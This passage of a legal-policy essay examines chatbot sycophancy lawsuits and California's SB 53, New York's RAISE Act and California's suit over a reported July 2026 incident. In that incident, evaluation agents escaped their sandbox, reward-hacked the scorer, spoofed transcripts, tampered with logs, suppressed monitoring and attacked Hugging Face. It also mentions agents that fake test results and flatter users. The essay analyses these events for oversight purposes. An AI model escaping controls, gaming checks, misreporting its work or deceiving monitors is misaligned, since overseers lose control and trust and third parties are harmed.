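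Negligence is the closest of the four claims to a duty to monitor and correct. Many states require manufacturers to warn about dangers they discover after a sale, and in California a jury can find a manufacturer negligent for failing to recall or repair a product that it knew, or should have known, was dangerous. Courts have sometimes hesitated to impose such duties because tracing thousands of sold products, such as lawnmowers, is expensive. That concern hardly applies to a chatbot, because the company runs it on its own servers and can quickly change it for every user.

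#### Unfair or deceptive practices

State consumer protection laws forbid statements that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important to them. An attorney general usually doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that a particular person was harmed, but consumers who sue generally have to show a loss. Many states also ban unfair practices, often defined as those that cause substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and the benefits don't outweigh.

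The company's knowledge matters most when its records contradict its advertising. Suppose the developer called its chatbot "a trustworthy companion for difficult times" while its own monitoring showed that the chatbot confirmed thousands of users' delusions each week. An attorney general could use that contradiction as evidence of deception. It would be much harder to sue a company for deception if it had made no promises about its chatbot.

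The states have relied heavily on this route. The Kentucky Attorney General (2026) alleges that Character Technologies marketed its chatbot as harmless entertainment when it was dangerous. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight suits of October 2026 mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, but also that it falsely presented ChatGPT as generally trustworthy and reliable. The second allegation could cover mild flattery that caused no serious harm.

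The same suits cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI was working to manipulate users and make them dependent. That claim fits poorly with the letter's definition, in which the harm is unintended, and with OpenAI's account that the sycophancy was an accident. The states don't need to prove that OpenAI intended to manipulate users to prove that its safety claims were misleading.

A consumer protection case can also create a specific duty to monitor, because a court order or settlement can require a company to change its practices. Law360's *Meta Makes $17B Deal With States Over Child Harms* reports that Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion and reform Facebook and Instagram to settle claims, including that it hid or played down harm to minors. A similar settlement with a chatbot company could require regular sycophancy tests and would bind the company more firmly than the letter does.

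### What courts have decided

So far there are many allegations and few rulings. Moen's survey of court records, *ai chatbot lawsuits* (2026), reports that no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury by 25 October 2026.

The most important ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google in a federal court in Florida, alleging that the Character.AI app had caused the death by suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. Her claims included product liability, wrongful death and deceptive practices. On 20 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway dismissed the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress and let nearly all the others proceed. At this stage a judge assumes that the claimant's allegations are true, so the ruling did not decide whether the app caused Setzer's death.

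Conway held that the app was a product to the extent that the claims concerned defects in it and not "ideas or expressions within the app". She wrote that the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects", as quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. She cited alleged defects including a lack of age checks and of tools for reporting problems.

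It is unclear which side of this line flattery falls on. A single flattering sentence looks like expression, but a tendency to flatter looks more like a design defect, because the company produced it by choosing what to reward in training. A claimant would therefore do better to challenge the training and the lack of testing than the chatbot's particular words, though a jury will probably find the words more moving.

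The case ended before Conway answered the question. The parties announced a settlement in principle in January 2026, and Garcia permanently withdrew the case on 15 October. The terms of her agreement are not on the court's docket. Other families also settled. Character.AI had filed for bankruptcy on 12 October, citing legal, regulatory and operational "headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). The company is looking for a buyer and will close the platform if it doesn't find one.

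In *Raine v. OpenAI*, which is ongoing, Adam Raine's parents sued in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, after he died by suicide at 16. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that they claim wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, and allege that OpenAI could have blocked conversations about self-harm with technology it already used to block requests for copyrighted material. Proof of this would be strong evidence that a safer design was feasible. The parents also rely on the consumer expectations test, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes.

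*Raine* is one of 12 cases that a California court combined for joint management in early 2026 as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about self-harm, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Five of the eight cases in the original request to combine them concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). None of the cases had reached a verdict by late October. Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers only in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

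Several of the suits are about GPT-4o and allege something close to sycophancy:

- In *Shamblin*, the family of a 23-year-old man alleges that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after its upgrade to GPT-4o, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025).
- A man with bipolar disorder alleges that GPT-4o encouraged his manic thinking before he attempted suicide, as Carroll (2026), in *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt*, reports.
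- *Lyons* concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself. His estate alleges that ChatGPT's design contributed to his death and that OpenAI failed to warn of the risks. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause the case while a state court hears a separate one about the mother's death, the Daily Journal (2026) reports.
- Paul Hebert alleges months of psychological harm in 2025. He says he notified OpenAI four times that he was suicidal and received no response, according to Tech Observer (2026).

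Hebert's allegation is unusual because it concerns what users told OpenAI rather than what the company's monitoring found. If it is true, OpenAI would have known about his case even if it had chosen not to monitor for such problems.

### The defences

#### Whether a chatbot is a product

Product liability law developed around physical goods, and courts used to resist treating algorithms as products. *Artificial Intelligence, Judicial Evolution, and Insurance* (Henson, 2026) describes recent decisions as a turning point. *Garcia* is one sign of the change, though a trial judge's early ruling doesn't bind other courts. Arguing that an algorithm isn't a product can't defeat a whole lawsuit, because negligence and deceptive practices claims don't require a product.

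#### Speech

Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment barred all of Garcia's claims because users have a right to receive what the chatbot says. Judge Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, but wrote that she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. FIRE, a free speech group, criticises her analysis as cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* and argues that courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades.

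FIRE has a point about books and films, where courts have worried that liability would frighten authors into silence. The analogy is weaker for flattery that no author wrote and that the company regards as a fault. OpenAI would struggle to argue that it wanted to express the replies it withdrew. But the defence doesn't depend entirely on what OpenAI wanted, because users may have an interest in hearing from a chatbot that takes their side.

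Companies might also rely on Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for publishing information that someone else provides. The Congressional Research Service has examined whether it covers generative AI. The protection looks weak for chatbots because the company's model writes the reply, although the user supplies the delusion. Claimants can also avoid the issue by suing over a product's design. In March 2026 a California jury held Meta and YouTube liable in such a case, over a young woman's addiction to social media, according to Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*.

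#### Causation

Causation is probably the best defence against a claim about flattery, as it is under the EU's manipulation ban. The developer in the hospital case would argue that the illness caused the relapse. In California, the claimant would have to show only that a defect was a substantial factor in the harm, not the sole cause, and might be able to do so with six weeks of logs. But the claim would probably fail if the conversation were shorter or the user's views had hardly changed.

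Causation is even harder to prove when the user harms someone else. A widow is suing OpenAI over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI responds that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

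#### Misuse

In product liability, misuse means using a product in a way its maker could not reasonably foresee, whether or not the user intends harm. OpenAI raised this defence in its formal answer to the Raines in November 2025, attributing Adam's death at least partly to misuse. It pointed out that its terms forbid users to bypass safety measures and forbid minors to use ChatGPT without a parent's consent.

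This defence may reduce OpenAI's share of the blame if the facts support it, but prohibiting a behaviour in the terms of use doesn't make it unforeseeable. A month earlier, OpenAI had published its estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning, so it can hardly call such conversations unexpected. The defence is even weaker for ordinary sycophancy, because asking a chatbot for reassurance is an ordinary and predictable use.

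### Does monitoring increase liability?

OpenAI's defence in the Florida State case depends partly on what it could have known, and its estimate of how many users are suicidal may now count against it in *Raine*. A cautious lawyer might conclude that a company should measure as little as possible, because claimants cannot show a jury how often its chatbot confirms delusions if the company never records it.

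Suppose a chatbot seriously harms 40 people a year, all of them sue, and each successful claim costs $5 million. Suppose also that having internal records doubles each claimant's chance of winning, from 30 to 60 per cent.

| What the company does | People harmed | Chance of each winning | Expected damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't monitor | 40 | 30% | $60 million |
| Monitors but fixes nothing | 40 | 60% | $120 million |
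| Monitors and prevents half the harm | 20 | 60% | $60 million |
| Monitors and prevents three quarters | 10 | 60% | $30 million |

On these figures, monitoring saves the company money only if it leads to a fix that prevents more than half the harm, and monitoring without fixing anything costs it the most.

The table probably overstates how much a company gains by not knowing about a risk. Strict liability doesn't depend on what the company knew, and failure-to-warn and negligence claims also cover risks it should have known about, which for a large developer now include sycophancy. A jury may decide that refusing to measure a well-known danger is itself careless, and a good monitoring programme is evidence of care, so the chance of losing may not double.

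A company that doesn't test for problems will still have internal messages about them, because staff notice problems that nobody measured. Claimants in US lawsuits can demand those messages. OpenAI's expert testers, for example, thought the April 2025 model "felt" slightly off. A message like that could look worse in a lawsuit if the company had run no test, because it would show that the company had a reason to investigate and didn't.

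The rules of evidence give companies some protection when they fix a problem. Federal courts don't allow a claimant to use a later repair as proof that a product was defective or its maker negligent. California's narrower rule covers negligence claims, but the state's Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that it doesn't cover strict liability, which most of the ChatGPT claimants allege. Neither rule generally excludes evidence of the tests that revealed the problem.

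Companies therefore still have an incentive not to monitor their chatbots, and it is strongest for mild flattery. Few people will win damages because a chatbot overpraised a business plan, so a company that ignores such flattery risks little. Measuring it, however, creates a record that an attorney general could compare with the company's advertising. Legislators could keep monitoring records out of court, but that would deprive injured people of their best evidence. It would be better to require every company to monitor, so that none gains by not doing so, and to reduce penalties for those that promptly fix the problems they find.

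### The EU's Product Liability Directive

In the EU, Directive (EU) 2024/2853 expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet. The directive replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An older chatbot may come under the new rules if a major update amounts to a substantial modification.

If the user in the hospital case lived in the EU, they would have to prove that the chatbot was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but they would not have to prove fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must take into account foreseeable use, the product's ability to keep learning, and the needs of the people it is meant for. Compensable damage includes medically recognised harm to psychological health, so a psychotic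 relapse should qualify, but lost friendships and an inflated opinion of a manuscript would not.

The directive also makes a company's records easier to obtain. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. If a case is too technically complex for the claimant to prove in full, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. A company that never monitored its chatbot has less to disclose, but it could still lose because of this second presumption.

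In most member states, a company can escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time was too limited for anyone to discover the defect, but the company's own knowledge is irrelevant. A separate defence covers defects that probably did not exist when the product went on the market, unless they come from software updates under the company's control or from its failure to supply updates needed to keep the product safe. A developer that knows its model tends to flatter users and doesn't correct this could therefore have to compensate people injured as a result. The directive doesn't require developers to look for the tendency, and no authority can use the directive to order a fix.

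A company's best argument would be that it supplied information, which the directive's preamble excludes from the definition of a product. That exclusion is in line with *Krone-Verlag*, a 2021 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. An Austrian newspaper had mistakenly advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

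The flu chatbot's advice about leftover tablets looks similar to the newspaper's single mistake, but a sycophantic chatbot will produce new mistakes for anyone who pushes back. The claimant could therefore argue that the defect is in the software that generates the advice. Conway drew a similar distinction in *Garcia*, and European courts will now have to decide whether to accept it.

The directive covers only some legal claims over AI. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate law to make it easier to sue over careless use of AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

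### Proposals for a statutory duty of care

Some US legislators want to write these duties into statute rather than rely on judges to extend old law. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would apply product liability law to AI systems and let victims of chatbot harm sue developers, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. Maryland's legislature considered a chatbot liability bill, *SB827*, in 2026, and supporting testimony cited the deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine. California considered including in Adam's Law a general duty to avoid unreasonable risks to children, but left it out.

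Some states already impose duties of this kind to protect children. The attorneys general's letter mentions two laws, neither written specifically for chatbots. Vermont's design code imposes a duty of care on businesses that offer online services to minors, and a Maryland law requires companies to assess the impact of such services.

A federal law like the AI LEAD Act would mostly settle whether a chatbot is a product. It would do less to help plaintiffs prove causation, so someone whose chatbot encouraged them to drop two friends would still struggle to win damages. A duty of care would address that kind of flattery only if a public authority could enforce it without waiting for an injury. The authority would also need specific requirements to check, because a company told only to "take reasonable care" can decide for itself whether flattery deserves any attention. A more specific duty would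 require the company to test each update for sycophancy, sample conversations about health and relationships afterwards, and act when the rate of sycophancy passes a published limit.

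## Frontier safety laws and the July 2026 break-in

California and New York have also passed laws meant to warn the state of possible disasters from the most capable AI models. Both laws have a clause on models that deceive their developer, a failure that customers might never see. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems while cheating on a test. California officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the break-in.

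### What the agents did

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The agents got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to leave the sandbox or to attack a real company.

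OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, alongside one from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, summarised the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. Within four hours they had developed a cheat that worked throughout the test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept such cheats, and some tried to tamper with logs. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to Mission Local.

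OpenAI first said that the agents were looking for the answers to the test. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that METR concluded they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. It adds that 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. Both explanations describe reward hacking, and the behaviour resembles that in experiments where later versions of OpenAI's o3 increasingly followed their grader's preferences.

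The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI. At the company's request, they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how it had responded. The public therefore knows much more about what the agents did than about why nobody stopped them sooner.

### What California's SB 53 requires

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to frontier developers. *California SB 53 September 2025* (California Legislature, 2025) defines these as companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. A pharmacy chain that rents a model therefore has no duties under this law. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

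A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, responds to incidents, and manages the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the developer's oversight. The developer decides how demanding its framework is. The developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a new model, and send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks of internal use, normally every three months.

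All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
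- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer in the circumstances that the clause discussed below describes.

The report can be short. It gives the date, a plain description of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. Reports are confidential, though the office will publish anonymised totals each year from 2027. Members of the public can also file reports through the portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, so Hugging Face could have filed one, but the office must review only developers' reports.

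The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers. For a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue, each penalty would be less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. The law doesn't directly require anyone to repair a model, but a company that promises repairs in its framework must make them.

### The deception clause and the July event

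The break-in did not kill or injure anyone, and the known financial damage was limited, so only the fourth kind of incident could apply. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) tested the event against this clause in July and found it unclear whether OpenAI had to report. The investigators' findings in August strengthened the argument that it had to.

The clause applies when a frontier model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer". The model need not be on sale, so the clause can apply even though OpenAI had not released one of the models involved. In July Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide their actions, and thought they might just have used every available means to solve the task. The spoofed transcripts and the attempts to tamper with logs now make deception much easier to argue. OpenAI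 could reply that the agents were trying to fool a scoring program, not the company. But OpenAI relied on that program to learn what its models could do, so fooling the program would also have misled OpenAI.

The deception must also serve "to subvert the controls or monitoring" of the developer. This condition is hard to apply because the agents' most serious act, escaping from the sandbox by exploiting a software flaw, subverted a control but was not clearly deceptive. Their clearest deception, faking records, was less serious and was done at least partly to get a better score. If the logs existed so that OpenAI could check how the agents had solved each task, tampering with them was an attempt to subvert monitoring. OpenAI would have a better defence if the logs were used only for scoring.

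#### The exclusion for evaluations

The behaviour must occur "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* interprets this as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, because the test was designed to elicit hacking on set tasks, while "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer. Their reading fits the words better. Under the broader reading, a company could avoid reporting almost anything a model did during a test, whatever the test was for.

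The exclusion makes sense because researchers regularly set traps to find out whether a model will lie to them, and the state would learn little from a report on every successful trap. It is harder to apply when a model goes further than the researchers intended. In a test that KQED describes, Anthropic's Mythos model had to escape from a closed system and contact the researcher who had set the task. The model did so, and then found a way to reach the wider internet. If a model used deception to take that kind of extra step, a developer could claim that the test had elicited it, and a regulator could answer that the researchers had asked for something else.

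#### The link to catastrophe

The last condition is that the model's behavior "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

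The July event involved an unsupervised cyberattack and an escape from control, but not mass injury or a billion dollars of damage. Arnold and Llerena think that scale of harm is the hardest condition to meet, because the event was several steps removed from it. They also point out that almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases the potential consequences of its actions.

But the clause requires a demonstration of increased risk, not a catastrophe, which the second kind of incident already covers. Hundreds of agents coordinated an attack on a real company for days, and some of them falsified records. If the same agents had attacked a hospital network or a payment system, the damage could have been far greater, and false records would have made the attack harder to stop. On the facts known since August, OpenAI probably should have reported the event. However, each of the last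 three conditions is open to dispute, and a company could decide in good faith that at least one was not met.

Under the clause, a developer can't tell whether it must report an incident until it knows whether its model was deceptive and how dangerous that was. Arnold and Llerena object that incident reports are supposed to produce this information. OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July, and the investigators published their findings 36 days later, long after a 15-day deadline would have passed. The 15-day period arguably restarts when a company discovers facts that turn an ordinary incident into a critical one, but SB 53 doesn't settle the point.

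### Whom OpenAI told

Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. Five days later, OpenAI identified them as its own. KQED reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other government authorities. The available accounts don't name the authorities, give dates for the contact, or show that OpenAI filed a report under SB 53.

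At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the hack "did not meet the threshold". He spoke before the investigators published their evidence of spoofed transcripts, and his view doesn't bind a court. But his office receives the reports, so a company could reasonably find his statement reassuring.

Accounts differ on when OpenAI noticed the attack. In July the company said that its security team had discovered anomalous activity, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, says OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days after the attack. Both could be true if staff saw unusual activity but did not recognise what it was. The difference would matter under SB 53 because the reporting deadline runs from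 discovery. A company with poor monitoring discovers incidents later and so can report them later.

Officials responded mostly by means other than SB 53. Bonta opened an investigation and issued subpoenas. A coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Members of Congress asked for records, with little success.

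OpenAI also asked California to strengthen the law, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports. This is a change of position, though a stricter law would also bind OpenAI's competitors.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it could not have applied in July 2026. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that brought it closer to SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Davis Polk explains that New York, like California, requires all frontier developers to report critical safety incidents and places its heaviest duties on the large ones.

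The main difference in New York's law is the reporting deadline. Developers will have 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). But Arnold and Llerena note that New York defines a critical safety incident exactly as California does, as does a similar Illinois law, SB 315. If OpenAI's agents did the same thing in February 2027, its lawyers would have to settle the same argument about deception and catastrophe before a shorter deadline.

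New York's Department of Financial Services will enforce the act and has broad power to make rules. It could explain what counts as a deceptive technique, or say that an evaluation of hacking is not one designed to elicit deception. Either would remove some doubt, but the department would still have to respect the catastrophic risk condition.

### California v. OpenAI

On 16 November, California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco. The front page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older statutes but not SB 53.

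One is the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. *California AG's Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* says legislators deliberately wrote it broadly enough to cover new forms of misleading behaviour. Bonta alleges that OpenAI promised robust monitoring and secure test environments but provided neither. The other statute concerns public nuisance, an old doctrine that lets the state stop conduct that endangers the community, such as polluting a river. The state will have to show that OpenAI's testing threatens the public and not just the companies its agents have already attacked.

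These statutes offer Bonta remedies that SB 53 lacks. SB 53 provides for a fine, but he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

#### What monitoring should have caught

Much of the case concerns monitoring. Bonta alleges that:

- in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources;
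- the attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI understood what had happened only after Hugging Face contacted it;
- agents also compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems;
- OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

He also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If the state proves these allegations, OpenAI will find it hard to call the July attack a surprise. The figure of 80 needs careful interpretation, because a loss of control could be anything from a brief connection to a forbidden website to an attack on a company.

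In its technical report, OpenAI says the guardrails on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe, which may help the state. Although OpenAI could use this to reassure customers, Bonta could present it as proof that the company had a working safeguard and didn't use it where the models were most dangerous. OpenAI has a reason to remove filters that block hacking, since a test of hacking ability is useless if they stop the model from trying. But it could have left a detector running that alerted staff without blocking anything.

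OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had since published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions or goals. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed incidents of their own. These disclosures make the problem look less like one company's negligence, but also more foreseeable.

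Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) quotes his claim that the company answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. If he is right, even an authority with subpoena powers has struggled to learn how often OpenAI's agents misbehave.

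#### Reward hacking as evidence

None of these laws forbids reward hacking by name. Bonta uses it as evidence that OpenAI's assurances were false, writing that the company built models that "cheat on tasks" and try to deceive monitors about it. This approach doesn't require a catastrophe or depend on what an agent intended. Except for the nuisance claim, it depends on what the company promised.

SB 53 could support a similar argument, because a large developer must follow its own framework and may not make misleading statements about doing so. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) reports that a watchdog group accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking this rule with an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and that the company denied it. Bonta now alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies before the July attack. If those policies were part of its published framework,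 failing to follow them would violate SB 53 even if the break-in was not a reportable incident.

Criminal law is hard to apply to the break-in. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, punishes people and organisations that break into computers intentionally, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI meant to attack Hugging Face. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had done the same thing, it would probably have broken the Act.

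### Everyday deception

Most reward hacking is much less dramatic. Arnold and Llerena describe a case from METR's research in which a model that was supposed to update a web app produced a screenshot of a fake version instead. Suppose a paying customer's coding agent cannot make a test pass, so it edits the test and reports success.

| Condition in SB 53 | July break-in | Agent that fakes a customer's test | Chatbot that flatters a user |
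|---|---|---|---|
| Deceives the developer | Probably | No, it deceives the customer | No, any false belief is the user's |
| Does so to subvert controls or monitoring | Arguably | No | No |
| Acts outside an evaluation designed to elicit this | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed | Almost never | Almost never |

The clause protects only developers from being deceived by their models, not customers. A model could invent test results for a thousand businesses without deceiving its developer. The rest of SB 53 doesn't cover such cases either, because its frameworks, risk summaries and rules on misleading statements all concern catastrophic risk, as does most of its whistleblower protection.

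A chatbot that stopped flattering users whenever it recognised a test would come closer to falling under the clause, because it would be deceiving its developer and defeating the monitoring, perhaps for months. The clause would still not cover it unless the developer could connect the concealment to mass injury or a billion dollars of damage.

### The argument over the limit

The best reason for a narrow law is the number of small incidents. At the rate OpenAI reported for GPT-5.4, a service sending 100 million replies a day would misstate or invent a tool's results in 207,000 of them. If each required a report, the Office of Emergency Services would receive too many to review and might overlook a serious one. The office similarly told Mission Local that the law does not aim to cover "every cybersecurity incident" at an AI company.

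Ordinary law is also better suited to smaller harms. A customer whose software fails because an agent faked a test can complain, cancel the contract or sue. Nobody can undo an attack that kills thousands of people, so it makes sense to impose special duties before one happens. The EU likewise requires incident reports on the most capable models only when the harm is serious.

Politics also explains some of the narrowness. In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill by Senator Scott Wiener that would have required annual outside audits and a means of shutting models down. Newsom argued that focusing on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. Wiener told KQED that he had worked hard to write a meaningful second bill, SB 53, that the governor would sign. He still considers it strong but believes SB 1047 would have covered the July incident.

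The case against the limit is that three of the four kinds of incident involve harm so serious that the state would probably hear of it anyway, so early warning has to come from smaller events. An agent that edits a test is pursuing a score by a route its developer didn't want, as were the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Those agents differed mainly in what they were able to do. Small shortcuts can lead to deception, so a developer whose coding agents fake results more often from one model to the next has reason to worry about what a stronger model will do. At present, the developer can keep that increase to itself.

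Companies that voluntarily disclose incidents also attract more scrutiny than those that don't. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of further incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants developers to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones, ideally with independent researchers. Its experience at OpenAI shows why independence matters, since the company decided what the investigators could examine.

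The annual review in SB 53 covers only the definitions of frontier models and developers, which determine who is bound by the law. Newsom's office says the law was designed to be updated, but legislators would have to change the definition of a critical safety incident themselves.

Arnold and Llerena propose requiring reports of events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in dangerous fields, or that show a safety or security failure. The July break-in would qualify on all three. To limit the burden of reporting, they would allow slower deadlines for less urgent events and let companies combine and anonymise some reports. They also want minimum standards for risk assessments, so that companies can't avoid reporting by assessing less.

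The same approach could cover everyday reward hacking without requiring a report on every faked test. A large developer could send the state a quarterly figure for how often its agents misreport their results, measured the same way each time, and explain any sharp rise. OpenAI already measures such rates, so it would have little extra work to do. The state would need people able to question the figures, because a falling rate could mean that the agents had become either more honest or better at hiding their misreporting.
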